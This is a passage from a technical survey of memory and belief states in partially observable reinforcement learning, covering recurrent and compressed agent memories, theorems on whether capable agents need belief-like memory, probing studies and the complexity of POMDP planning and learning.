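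Transformers have changed reinforcement learning less than they have changed language processing. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a compact state that a transformer carries from step to step, and to the computation needed for attention, which grows with the square of the sequence length. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which transformers retained information well but failed to work out which past actions had led to a later reward. For example, an agent may recall that it picked up a key 500 steps ago without learning that this is why the door opened.

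Recent recurrent agents often use linear memories, which multiply each stored number by a constant and add a weighted copy of the new input. In the Tiger problem, such a memory can track the lead (growls heard from one side minus growls heard from the other) while the agent listens, because the lead is a running sum. The network needs a nonlinear part only to reset the sum when a door opens.

In the October 2026 benchmark *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin tested whether an agent has to learn its memory at all. They compared two recurrent networks: the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which learned gates control how much of the memory each input overwrites, and the linear recurrent unit (LRU). In the frozen versions, they left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the other layers, which turn the memory into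 actions. This cut the number of trained parameters by 47% to 70%, depending on the learning algorithm and network.

| Test | GRU | Frozen GRU | LRU | Frozen LRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay over which the agent always recalls one bit (steps) | 128 | 128 | 512 | 256 |
| POPGym, average return over 18 settings | about 0.435 | 0.386 | 0.458 | 0.464 |
| Simulated robots with positions or velocities hidden, 7 settings | 842.8 | 772.9 | 831.9 | 791.8 |
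| Games played from images, 4 tasks | 0.676 | 0.643 | 0.624 | 0.694 |

A random linear memory works because it mixes past inputs without destroying them. Each stored number is a fading sum of everything the agent has seen. With many such numbers fading at different rates, the trained layers can learn to pick out what they need. The rate matters a great deal, since a factor of 0.99 per step leaves about 8% of a cue after 256 steps, while 0.9 leaves practically nothing. The trained layers matter too, since the frozen LRU's average on POPGym fell from 0.464 to 0.392 when Wang and colleagues froze the small layers after each recurrent unit as well.

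The frozen GRU did worse than the trained one on all three sets of control tasks, and 11% worse on POPGym. An earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues found that agents with frozen networks failed on tasks that require counting. A random memory retains a cue well, but a counter has to change in a precise way at each step, as the Tiger lead does. Averages over many tasks can hide such failures. The POBAX benchmark, which *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* uses, makes scores easier to interpret by comparing recurrent agents with one that has no memory and one that sees the full state. If the last two score about the same, the task is a poor test of memory.

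A small experiment in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) has this weakness. The policy receives an explicit mean and a measure of uncertainty instead of a general-purpose memory. The agent must guess a hidden label, +1 or −1, from readings that equal the label plus noise. The amount of noise varies between episodes, and the agent doesn't see it. The reward is +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, with 0.05 subtracted for each extra reading. The table shows average returns over three training runs.

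| What the policy receives | All training noise levels | Noisiest training episodes | More noise than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.630 |
| Recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.820 | 0.643 |
| Mean and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.822 | 0.650 |

The mean and uncertainty did slightly better than the recurrent summary when the noise was high, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Memory of any kind added at most 0.02, so the task could hardly have shown a large effect. The task also suits this summary unusually well, because the number of readings, their mean and their spread form an information state, containing everything that the readings reveal about the label and the noise. In the Hideout Ant Tag experiments of Gupta and colleagues, where the belief had separate peaks, a mean and covariance left out what the agent needed. Xiao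 also trained the policy's memory to match the true mean and uncertainty given the readings, which the simulator could supply. This didn't help either, and the return under extra noise fell to 0.634.

### Language-model agents that compress their own history

When a language-model agent uses a text log as its memory, long tasks take a lot of compute because the model processes the log again at every step. The log can also exceed the model's input limit. Common remedies are to keep only a window of the last K interactions or to have a model summarise the log at regular intervals.

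Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StateComp*, argue that age is a poor guide to what the agent can drop. An error message is essential while the agent looks for the cause and useless once it has fixed the problem, whereas a constraint in the original instructions may matter until the end. StateComp therefore reconsiders every past interaction at each step:

1. A frozen language model reads the interaction together with the current state of the task, in at most 5,120 tokens.
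2. A small classifier, or router, uses the model's internal activity to label the interaction as one to keep in full or one that is ready for compression.
3. The program joins neighbouring interactions that are ready into a span. It has the span summarised only if it contains at least four interactions and 1,000 tokens, since a summary of a short span can cost more than it saves.
4. The summary replaces the original text. The agent can't get the original back.

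To train the router, Wang and colleagues used a language model to help annotate recorded runs with the first step at which each interaction was no longer needed. They based each judgment on what the agent already knew at that step, and used later events only to rule out a deletion when the agent went on to need the detail. Of the 244,526 examples, 6% were ready for compression.

On a benchmark of 260 coding, office, security and web tasks, StateComp cut total tokens by 52%, from 698 million to 333 million, while the average reward went from 0.699 to 0.703. The table compares it with simpler methods on a fixed subset of 40 tasks.

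| Memory | Average reward | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.675 | 75.5 |
| Last 5 interactions | 0.564 | 118.1 |
| Last 20 interactions | 0.687 | 80.8 |
| Summary at fixed intervals (n = 5) | 0.702 | 94.9 |
| StateComp | 0.715 | 43.8 |

Keeping only five interactions earned less reward and used more tokens than keeping all of them, probably because the agent repeated some work whose results it had lost. With 40 tasks, the small differences in reward between the better methods may be due to chance, but the difference in tokens is large. On this subset, StateComp also reduced token use for four other language models by 19% to 69%, and their average rewards rose slightly. The token totals leave out the computation StateComp uses to read the history.

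The label "ready" is an informal version of the conditions for an information state, because once the summary replaces the original text, the loss of that text should make no difference to what the agent can achieve. The annotators could check this only against what happened next in each recorded run, whereas the theorem requires it for every action the agent might take. The router is also unreliable, and a typical version scores a ready interaction above one the agent still needs only about 71% of the time. StateComp therefore compresses only when the router's score is high, since deleting an interaction too early can ruin the rest of the task, while keeping one too long wastes tokens.

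## Whether good performance requires belief-like memory

An agent that keeps a belief can act optimally, but the theorem that establishes this doesn't show that an agent must have something like a belief in its memory to act well. The full belief is not always necessary, since the expected output alone is enough in the machine example. Knowing that a policy is optimal also reveals little about its memory. Lambrechts points out that the summary behind any optimal policy is sufficient for optimal control, but this is true by definition. How much of the belief an agent must keep to perform well is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the agent has to be good at.

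### Turning predictions into bets

Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does well on a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Their proof assumes that the agent sees the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to hidden states, using goals such as making a certain transition happen at most k times in n attempts. The agent's first action commits it to "at most k" or "more than k". After that, acting at random until it has made its n attempts is optimal, because there is no deadline. The first action therefore reveals what the agent knows about the transition's probability, even if every state looks the same. This strategy needs no memory of observations, so the result shows that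 the agent must know the model, but not that it must have memory. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals refer to observations instead of hidden states, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, does use goals about observations, and derives a requirement on memory from them:

1. Take a test, such as "listen and hear a growl on the left". After history h it succeeds with probability p.
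2. The agent bets on success or failure through a separate signal that does not affect the world. The environment then carries out the test's actions, and the agent wins or loses the bet.
3. Let m be the distance of p from one half. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. Regret is the share of the best winning probability that the agent misses. If the agent places the worse bet with probability w, its regret is w × 4m/(1 + 2m).
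4. Low average regret over many histories and tests therefore limits w wherever the margin m is large. Suppose the average regret is 0.02 and half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25. On those bets, the agent chooses the worse side at most 6% of the time on average.
5. Two histories with the same memory lead to the same betting probabilities. If the better bet is success after one history and failure after the other, the two values of w add up to 1. When both margins are at least m, the average regret over the two histories is then at least half of 4m/(1 + 2m).

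In the Tiger problem, the growl sequences left-left and right-right-right-left both end with a growl on the left. The next growl comes from the left with probability 0.83 after the first sequence and 0.17 after the second. An agent that remembers only the last growl must bet the same way after both, so its average regret over the two is at least 0.40. An agent that remembers the difference between the number of left and right growls has no regret.

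These bets can miss distinctions that matter for reward. In Tiger, the next growl comes from the left with probability 0.745 when the left leads by one growl and 0.829 when it leads by two, so left is the better bet in both cases. An agent that remembered only which side leads would bet optimally, but the optimal Tiger policy listens after a lead of one and opens a door after a lead of two. Nayebi proves more generally that two POMDPs can have the same best bet on every test but different probabilities, so perfect betting is not enough to identify the predictive state.

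The remedy is to let the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lottery wins 80% of the time, the agent should take it at a lead of one and take the test at a lead of two. Nayebi shows that if the agent faces K lotteries with evenly spaced chances, the fraction of them over which it prefers the test estimates p. The mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

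### What the theorems assume

The agent must do well on average across a family of bets, and enough of them must have a clear margin in each direction. Otherwise an agent that always bets on success could have low regret without distinguishing any histories. The separate betting signal is a milder assumption, and Nayebi argues that it loses no generality because an agent could always commit privately to one of two plans before acting.

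The theorems also set only a minimum on which histories the memory must separate. An agent that stores its whole history meets this minimum, so the memory need not be compact or made of probabilities. Two agents must have equivalent memories only if we also assume that neither separates more histories than the clear bets require.

Nayebi remarks that one-step goals do not require an accurate model. In the version where the agent sees the state, it bets on how often a transition happens in n attempts. With one attempt, it only needs to know whether the probability is above one half, so it should make the same bet at 0.6 as at 0.9. With 100 attempts and a bet on whether the transition happens more than 75 times, it should make opposite bets at these two probabilities. The average error in the recovered probabilities is bounded by a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n plus a term that depends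 on the regret.

An agent that cares only about its next reward may need very little memory. In the Tiger problem, if the agent can wait at no penalty, it waits for ever and has nothing to remember. Such an agent can still need memory when its next reward depends on the hidden state. Without the option to wait, it has to track how many more growls it has heard from one side than the other to know when to open a door.

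In practice, most agents train on one fixed reward, and Nayebi's theorems don't settle whether these agents need belief-like memory. Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must separate internal states "that are never tested by the goals". The argument in step 5 still partly applies. If two histories share a memory but need different actions, the agent loses reward after at least one of them. With a single reward, however, many histories with different beliefs may need the same actions for the rest of the run.

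### The smallest memory that copies an expert

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, calculate how little an agent must remember to reproduce a given expert's behaviour. In the simplest case, two histories that end in the same observation can share a memory value if the expert acts the same way after both, and continues to do so after anything that could follow both.

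For example, a robot sees which of two sides to grasp an object from and which of two slots to place it in, and then has to wait. While it waits, the expert's action is the same in all four cases, but the robot needs two bits of memory for its later decisions. It needs one bit after grasping and none after placing. If the robot will be shown the correct slot again before placing the object, it does not need to remember the slot.

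In one experiment, an early probe revealed which of up to 512 masses an object had. The mass changed how the arm moved but never what the expert did, so the grasp required no memory. The learned memories held at most 0.1 bit at that stage, and the robot succeeded in 91% to 99% of trials. In another task, the expert's first action depended only on which quarter of the range a hidden number fell in. The memory held about two bits whether there were 32 or 512 possible numbers. Networks that also had to identify the hidden mass or number stored up to 8.7 bits.

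A memory this small is harder to learn. In the hardest version of the two-decision task with image input, none of eight ordinary training runs produced a sufficient memory. When Li and colleagues also trained the network to predict the expert's future behaviour, six of eight runs did, and the success rate rose from 8% to 57%. This extra training could also make the network store more than it needed. An agent may therefore benefit from a richer memory while it learns, even if it can do without one later. The calculation assumes a fixed expert, whereas an agent learning from reward does not know in advance which distinctions matter.

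Agents trained on the same reward can also succeed equally well but organise their internal states differently. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks of the same design on a maze in which the agent could see its state. One learned with DQN, which estimates action values, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both solved the maze. DQN gave similar internal states to positions that were equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, while PPO gave similar internal states to positions with the same best action. Grouping by best action keeps less information about the task than a belief would. A third method, which learns values but collects data as PPO does, gave the same result as DQN, so the learning objective appears to be the cause.

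### What trained memories hold

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent network with Q-learning on problems whose models they knew. They could therefore compute the true belief, or approximate it with particles, and estimate how many bits of information the network's memory carried about that belief.

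One problem was a T-shaped maze with a corridor of length 50, in which the agent must remember from the start which way the treasure lies. Since nothing in the maze is random, the belief always identifies one of 102 states, which takes 6.67 bits. The best networks carried about 6.5 of these bits. Networks that carried more tended to earn higher returns (correlation 0.82), and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

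The task requires much less than the full belief, although these figures seem to show that good performance depends on it. The agent has to remember one bit, the direction of the treasure, and recognise the crossroads when it gets there. The other 5.7 bits are its position in the corridor. Tracking position helps a network trained with Q-learning estimate Q-values, because the discounted value of the treasure rises as the agent gets closer. Lambrechts and colleagues note that Q-values generally require a richer summary than the optimal policy does. The 5-bit threshold may therefore come from the learning method.

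The experiments also included hidden variables that had no effect on reward, like the television in the heated room. During training, the memory came to carry more information about the relevant variables and less, though not zero, about the irrelevant ones. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the memory still carried more information about them than about the relevant ones.

Mutual information also gives a memory that stores the entire history the same score as one that stores only the belief, because the belief is a function of the history. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They train one network to translate memory states into beliefs and another to translate beliefs back into memory states. The memory and the belief are equivalent only if both translations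 are accurate and lead to the same returns. If the memory keeps extra details of the past, the second translation is inaccurate, because several memory states then correspond to one belief.

Kuo and colleagues compared agents that learned from reward alone with agents whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. The tasks included the Tiger problem and slot machines with unknown payouts. Even when both reached optimal policies, the memories trained on prediction were closer to the belief. The prediction-trained agents also did better on tasks that required seeking information. In one, one of ten slot machines pays 5 and the others pay 1, while an eleventh pays little but reveals which machine is best. The results suggest that an agent can act almost optimally without a compact belief, but that training a memory towards one makes some good policies easier to find.

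*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that transformers trained to predict the next symbol arrange their internal activity so that a linear map recovers the belief. Good performance does not require this arrangement. The same paper mentions a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves one of the test tasks perfectly without it.

### Hidden automata: when reward alone teaches the state

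In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether agents that learn from reward also learn the hidden state. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states according to the symbols it receives. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it receives a reward of 1 at the end if the automaton is in an accepting state.

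In the parity task, for example, the agent must finish with an even number of 1s. The best agent tracks whether the count is odd or even. It always succeeds if it controls the last symbol and succeeds half the time if it does not, which gives a 75% success rate overall. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best possible rate, so random play, which succeeds 50% of the time, scores 0.67. Allchin also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the automaton's state from the network's activity. To check that the network had enough capacity to represent the states, Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network directly on them, and it learned them perfectly.

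Learning from reward was much less reliable. On parity, the simple algorithm A2C scored 0.66, no better than random play, and the probe did no better than always guessing the most common state. Five times as much training did not help. On a task that requires counting in threes, the longer training raised A2C's score from 0.51 to 0.95 and made the state readable by the probe. PPO did better on both tasks, but its score fell from 0.94 when counting in threes to 0.46 when counting in elevens.

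Allchin then generated 153 new automata and trained five PPO agents on each. The table groups the automata by whether the probe achieved at least half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state, and by whether the agents scored at least 0.85.

| Type of automaton | Number | State not recovered | State recovered, low score | State recovered, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
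| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two states to the same next state, so the agent can never discard the past. In parity, for example, a single random symbol late in the run makes the final count equally likely to be odd or even, so the reward gives almost no information about whether an early choice was good. Allchin offers this as a possible reason why agents fail to learn such tasks, but the proof applies only to agents whose later choices ignore the symbols in between. Agents could learn all the automata extracted from seven business process logs, but on an automaton for the EAN barcode checksum they scored only about 0.18, and the probe could not recover the state.

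Of the 28 automata with high scores, 26 also had a readable state, and the other 2 were among the 106 in the "not recovered" column. This is good evidence that high reward and state tracking occur together when the reward depends on the state, but it does not show that agents track states they do not need. The tasks also involve no uncertainty of the kind that beliefs represent, as Allchin acknowledges, because the observed symbols always determine the state exactly, so the agent only has to compute and remember it.

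### Whether the agent uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the agent may not use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a language model that moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. The model could see the whole grid, so this was not a POMDP. In three failures they examined, the model chose a direction even though it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. Replacing the model's reasoning text with text from another decision changed its action to match the new text. Probes could accurately read the state from the model's internal activity, but editing that activity had much less effect.

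Editing a network's activations along a probe's direction is a stronger test of whether the agent uses the information than decoding it with the probe. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most probes of an agent trained on this box-pushing puzzle had little causal effect, and only the probe for the directions in which boxes would move had a strong one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), edits based on probes made an agent form and carry out worse plans, which suggests that the agent was using the information the probes decoded.

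Allchin's edits gave mixed results. In seven agents with extra training to predict the state or the next observation, editing the decoded state changed the action as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five agents trained on reward alone for another task, the figure ranged from 4% to 47%, and two of the five did no better than with random edits. A linear probe may also miss a state that is present in a form it cannot read, so Allchin tried a nonlinear probe, which still found no adequate trace of the state in 103 of the 106 cases.

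An experiment to settle the question would need noisy observations, a belief that researchers can compute exactly, and agents trained on either one reward or many in the same world. The researchers would tighten a limit on memory size until returns began to fall, then check which histories with different beliefs the agent's memory still distinguished. Swapping the memories of two such histories mid-run would show whether the agent's actions depend on the difference. If Nayebi's account is right, agents trained on many rewards will need to keep more of the belief than agents trained on one. If agents with a small memory from the start fail to learn, but agents whose memory shrinks after training keep their returns, then belief-like memory helps an agent find a good policy but is not needed to carry it out.

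## When planning is tractable and how much past it needs

An agent that knows its model and tracks its belief still has to find a good policy. In an ordinary MDP with K states, K actions and K steps, dynamic programming finds one in about K⁴ operations. The usual POMDP planners do not guarantee both a reasonable running time and a good policy. Complexity theory explains why, and recent work has found conditions under which a planner can guarantee both.

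### What no planner can do in general

In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. A fast method for POMDPs would solve all of these problems quickly, including every problem in NP, which few researchers believe is possible. The result holds even if the transition rules never change and each state always gives the same observation.

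For problems with no fixed end, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given discounted value. Their result rules out only an exact answer, since a planner can still approximate the best value to any desired accuracy by ignoring rewards far enough in the future.

Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that the 1987 proof applied only to finding policies extremely close to the optimum, but later proofs extended it to errors of a fixed size. They also prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description. Restricting the agent to rules that use only the latest observation doesn't help either, because finding the best such rule is NP-hard.

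### A logic puzzle inside a POMDP

A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a puzzle called 3SAT, which has n variables and m clauses such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. 3SAT is NP-hard too. The corresponding POMDP works like this:

1. The world picks one of the m clauses at random, and the agent never sees which.
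2. At step j, the agent chooses "true" or "false" for variable j. The hidden state records whether any choice so far has satisfied the hidden clause.
3. After the last variable, the agent earns 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise.

This takes only about 2mn states. With no observations, a policy is a list of n choices, and its value is the share of clauses that the list satisfies. The best value is 1 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 1 − 1/m if it doesn't, so finding an optimal policy is enough to decide whether the puzzle has a solution. For example, with two variables and the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", every setting violates exactly one clause, so the best value is 0.75.

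If the agent could see the clause, it would set one variable to satisfy it and always earn 1. Because the clause is hidden, the agent needs a single plan that works for every clause. Repetition makes even approximating the best value hard. Suppose there are 100 clauses and 500 rounds, each with a fresh hidden clause, and the agent earns 1 only if it wins every round. The best value is 1 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, if it doesn't, so even a crude estimate of that value would show whether a solution exists.

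The problem becomes PSPACE-hard when some of the variables are set at random and the agent sees each random setting before its next choice. The best value is then 1 only if the agent has a strategy that wins whatever the random settings turn out to be.

### When old information stops mattering

Planning should be easier if the distant past has little effect on the current belief. Control theorists call the belief update a filter, and call it stable if two different starting beliefs tend to converge when updated with the same actions and observations. An agent with a stable filter can forget everything before the last N steps, assume some fixed belief at that point, and update from there to get a belief close to its true one.

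Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, turn this into a bound on the loss from using a window. They measure the overlap between two rows of a probability table by adding up the smaller entry in each column. The table's Dobrushin coefficient is the smallest overlap between any two rows. In their example, the rows (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0, 1/4) have pairwise overlaps of 2/3, 7/12 and 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/4.

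Let u be the smallest coefficient of the transition table under any action, and v the coefficient of the observation table. After n steps, the expected L1 distance between the two beliefs is at most 2cⁿ, where

c = (1 − u)(2 − v)

This holds as long as the assumed starting belief doesn't rule out any state that the true starting belief allows. If u = 0.5 and the sensor correctly identifies which of two states the system is in 80% of the time, then v = 0.4 and c = 0.8, so the distance is at most 0.023 after 20 steps. Kara and Yüksel plan over the finite set of beliefs that a window can produce, and prove that the loss shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer when c is below 1.

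The condition is restrictive. Listening in the Tiger problem leaves the tiger where it is, so u = 0, v = 0.3 and c = 1.7, and the theorem gives no guarantee. A perfect sensor reveals the state immediately, yet it has v = 0, which weakens the bound. The theorem therefore relies on random transitions to erase the past, and needs them under every action.

When a filter is stable, a window is also a safer memory for learning. Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces*, extend the analysis to continuous observations, which the agent rounds to a finite set. They prove that if the filter is stable, Q-learning on a window of rounded observations and actions converges to a near-optimal policy. With a poor memory, as in the two-state problem from Singh and colleagues, Q-learning can converge to a very bad policy.

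### Sensors that keep beliefs apart

Golowich and colleagues put their condition on the sensor and none on the transitions. Engineers can often add or improve sensors, but they usually can't change how the world moves. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′, the observation distributions that they predict are at least γ times as far apart as the beliefs:

‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖

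where Ob is the distribution of the observation under belief b, and both sides use the L1 distance. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 0.5. Listening in the Tiger problem has γ = 0.7, because the chance of a left growl is 0.15 + 0.7p. The growl after a door opens carries no information and has γ = 0, so the full Tiger problem fails the condition, which must hold at every step.

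Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can take exponential time if the sensor separates only pairs of states, assuming that 3SAT itself takes exponential time. Even when every pair of states looks different, mixtures of states can look the same. Suppose each state gives one of two observations with equal probability: A or B in state 1, C or D in state 2, A or C in state 3, and B or D in state 4. Any two of these states differ, but an even mixture of states 1 and 2 predicts the same observations as an even mixture of states 3 and 4.

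Under γ-observability, the filter forgets its starting belief quickly. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

1. The agent replaces its true belief with a uniform one over the S states. The divergence between the two is at most log S.
2. A transition can't increase the divergence, because it changes both beliefs in the same way.
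3. An observation lowers the divergence on average by the divergence between the two predicted observation distributions. By observability, this is at least (γ²/2)‖b − b′‖².

This argument alone gives too long a window. The reduction in step 3 shrinks as the beliefs approach each other, so the argument needs a window of about 1/(γ²ε) steps to reach an error of ε. Planning errors add up over the H steps of the problem, so ε must be much smaller than 1/H, which makes the window longer than the problem itself. Golowich and colleagues therefore study the square root of the divergence. They show that an observation either reduces the divergence substantially on average or makes it vary a lot from one observation to another. In both cases the average square root falls by a roughly constant factor. A refined version of the argument gives a window of order log(SH/ε)/γ⁴.

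The planner then treats each window as a state and works backwards from the last step. For some constant C, it finds a policy within ε of the best in time

H (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

where O and A are the numbers of observations and actions. For a fixed γ this is quasipolynomial, which means that the time for a problem of size K grows roughly as K^(log K). For K = 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ᴷ. The constants make the result purely theoretical, since the proof guarantees that the distance measure shrinks by only γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, less than one part in a trillion. It establishes how the window grows with the problem, but an engineer couldn't use it to choose a length.

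No planner can do much better in general if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which states that the time to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially in the number of variables n. Golowich and colleagues show this by modifying the puzzle so that the sensor reveals the whole hidden state with probability γ and a random state otherwise. The agent sets about √(γn) variables with each action, so a round lasts only √(n/γ) steps. With enough rounds, some will almost certainly pass without an informative observation. In those rounds the agent is as blind as in the original puzzle, so it can be sure of winning only if it knows a solution. For a fixed γ, the POMDP has size K of about 2^(c√n) for some constant c, so K^(log K) is 2 to a power proportional to n. A planner whose running time had a substantially smaller exponent than log K would therefore solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

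### Guessing the state correctly some of the time

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replaced observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some decoder, a possibly random rule that guesses the state from the current observation alone, is right with probability at least ρ in every state. Efroni and colleagues use the term more strictly, since the agent in their m-step decodable problems can identify the state with certainty from a window of recent history. Under ρ-decodability, the guess can be wrong most of the time, and the agent isn't told when it is right.

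For any fixed ρ, the planner of Dobson and colleagues finds a policy within ε of the best in time

poly(input size) × (C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

with constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. The argument follows the time since the last correct guess:

1. After each observation, the program draws a guess from the decoder and adds it to the record. The guess contains no new information, because it depends only on the observation.
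2. The decoder may be right more often in some states than in others. The proof therefore imagines a coin that lands heads with probability ρ/2 in every state. On heads the guess is certainly right, which Dobson and colleagues call a reveal. On tails, the observation and guess follow adjusted probabilities that leave the overall distribution unchanged.
3. If the agent knew that the last reveal was q steps ago, it would know the state at that time. It could then compute its belief from the actions and observations since then.
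4. The agent never sees the coin, so it keeps a probability w(q) for each q from 0 to L − 1. Its belief is the average of the L beliefs from step 3, weighted by w.
5. The weights depend on the whole history, but the agent can update them from their last values, the window of the last L steps and the new observation. The planner rounds the weights to a grid and applies dynamic programming to the combinations of window and rounded weights.

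The window can be short because a long run of wrong guesses is unlikely. The probability that L guesses are all wrong is at most (1 − ρ)ᴸ, which is below δ once L reaches ln(1/δ)/ρ. For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is about 9 steps. The full proof needs a longer window, L = (2/ρ) ln(4H²/ε), because it uses the coin's lower probability and must keep the total error small over the whole problem. For H = 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a permitted loss of ε = 1, this gives L = 43. Even with two states, two actions and two observations, there are then about 10³⁹ possible windows, so this planner is also theoretical.

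The method works even if the filter doesn't forget. Suppose a robot works in a building with two identical floors, and each camera image identifies the room but not the floor. Guessing the floor at random gives ρ = 0.5, however many rooms there are. If the robot is told at the start which floor it is on, that fact stays relevant forever, but an agent that keeps only a recent window eventually loses it. The weights in Dobson and colleagues' scheme preserve it, because a guess that names the wrong floor can't have been a reveal and so gets zero weight. Every belief in the average therefore starts from the right floor.

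They also give a problem in which the filter forgets very slowly even though its sensor meets an observability condition that uses Euclidean distance in place of L1. There are 2n states in two groups of n, and at each step the state moves to a random member of its own group. Half the time, the observation names two states, one from each group, and the true state is one of them. Otherwise it is a plus or minus sign, and the probability of a plus is ½ + 1/(4√n) in one group and ½ − 1/(4√n) in the other. Only the signs reveal anything about the group, so an agent that starts out unsure of its group must learn it from this small difference. With n = 10,000, the probabilities are 50.25% and 49.75%. The number of steps needed to bring the expected distance between the beliefs below ε is proportional to S log(1/ε), where S is the number of states. A planner that relied on a window of recent history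 would need one that is far too long, but a decoder that picks one of the two named states at random is right at least a quarter of the time.

| Sensor | Observability γ | Best decoder's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the true state half the time, otherwise a random one of S states | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1/(2S) |
| Listening in the Tiger problem | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Room visible, two identical floors | 0 | 0.5 |
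| Two groups of n states with a faint signal | at most 1/(4√n) | at least 0.25 |
| No information about S states | 0 | 1/S |

An observable sensor is always decodable. For each observation y, Dobson and colleagues construct a list of scores g(y), one per state, such that when the true state is s, the score of s averages 1 and every other score averages 0. The decoder guesses state t with probability proportional to the square of t's score. If the squared scores for every observation add up to at most M, the decoder is right with probability at least 1/M, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. When the sensor is observable, the scores can be chosen so that M = (1 + 2/γ)², which makes ρ at least γ²/9. The bound is loose. For listening in the Tiger problem it gives 0.05, while the best decoder achieves 0.85.

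The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues therefore also applies to decodable problems, so quasipolynomial time is the best possible for them. The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues scales better than that of Dobson and colleagues when the problem has many steps, because H appears in both the base and the exponent of the latter's formula. A designer can check decodability in practice, because a linear program quickly finds the best decoder and its ρ, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard.

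### Learning when the model is unknown

An agent that has to learn the model may need exponentially many attempts even if planning would be easy. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, illustrate this with a combination lock. The hidden state is either good or bad. The agent starts in the good state and stays there only if it takes the one correct action for each step. Any mistake moves it permanently to the bad state. The observations reveal nothing until the end, when the agent earns 1 if it is still in the good state. It can only try action sequences one by one, and ten choices among four actions give about a million sequences.

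The lock is 0.5-decodable, since a random guess between two states is right half the time. Once the agent knows the combination, planning is trivial. So decodability is enough for efficient planning but not for efficient learning.

Liu and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the observations to be weakly revealing. In the simplest version, the smallest singular value of the observation table must be at least some α > 0. Two beliefs with no state in common then cannot predict the same observations, and α sets how far apart their predictions must be. The condition is equivalent to observability up to factors that depend on the numbers of states and observations, and it requires at least as many observations as states. With fewer observations than states, the agent can use the next m observations under each possible sequence of actions. These are the tests used in predictive states,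 and their probabilities must determine the belief. For example, two corridors that look the same are distinguishable if they end differently within m steps. Exact decoding, by contrast, relies on the past m steps.

Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Keep every revealing model whose likelihood, given the data so far, is close to that of the best-fitting model.
2. Among these models, choose the one that promises the highest value, together with its optimal policy.
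3. Follow this policy for an episode.
4. Add the result to the data and discard the models that no longer fit.

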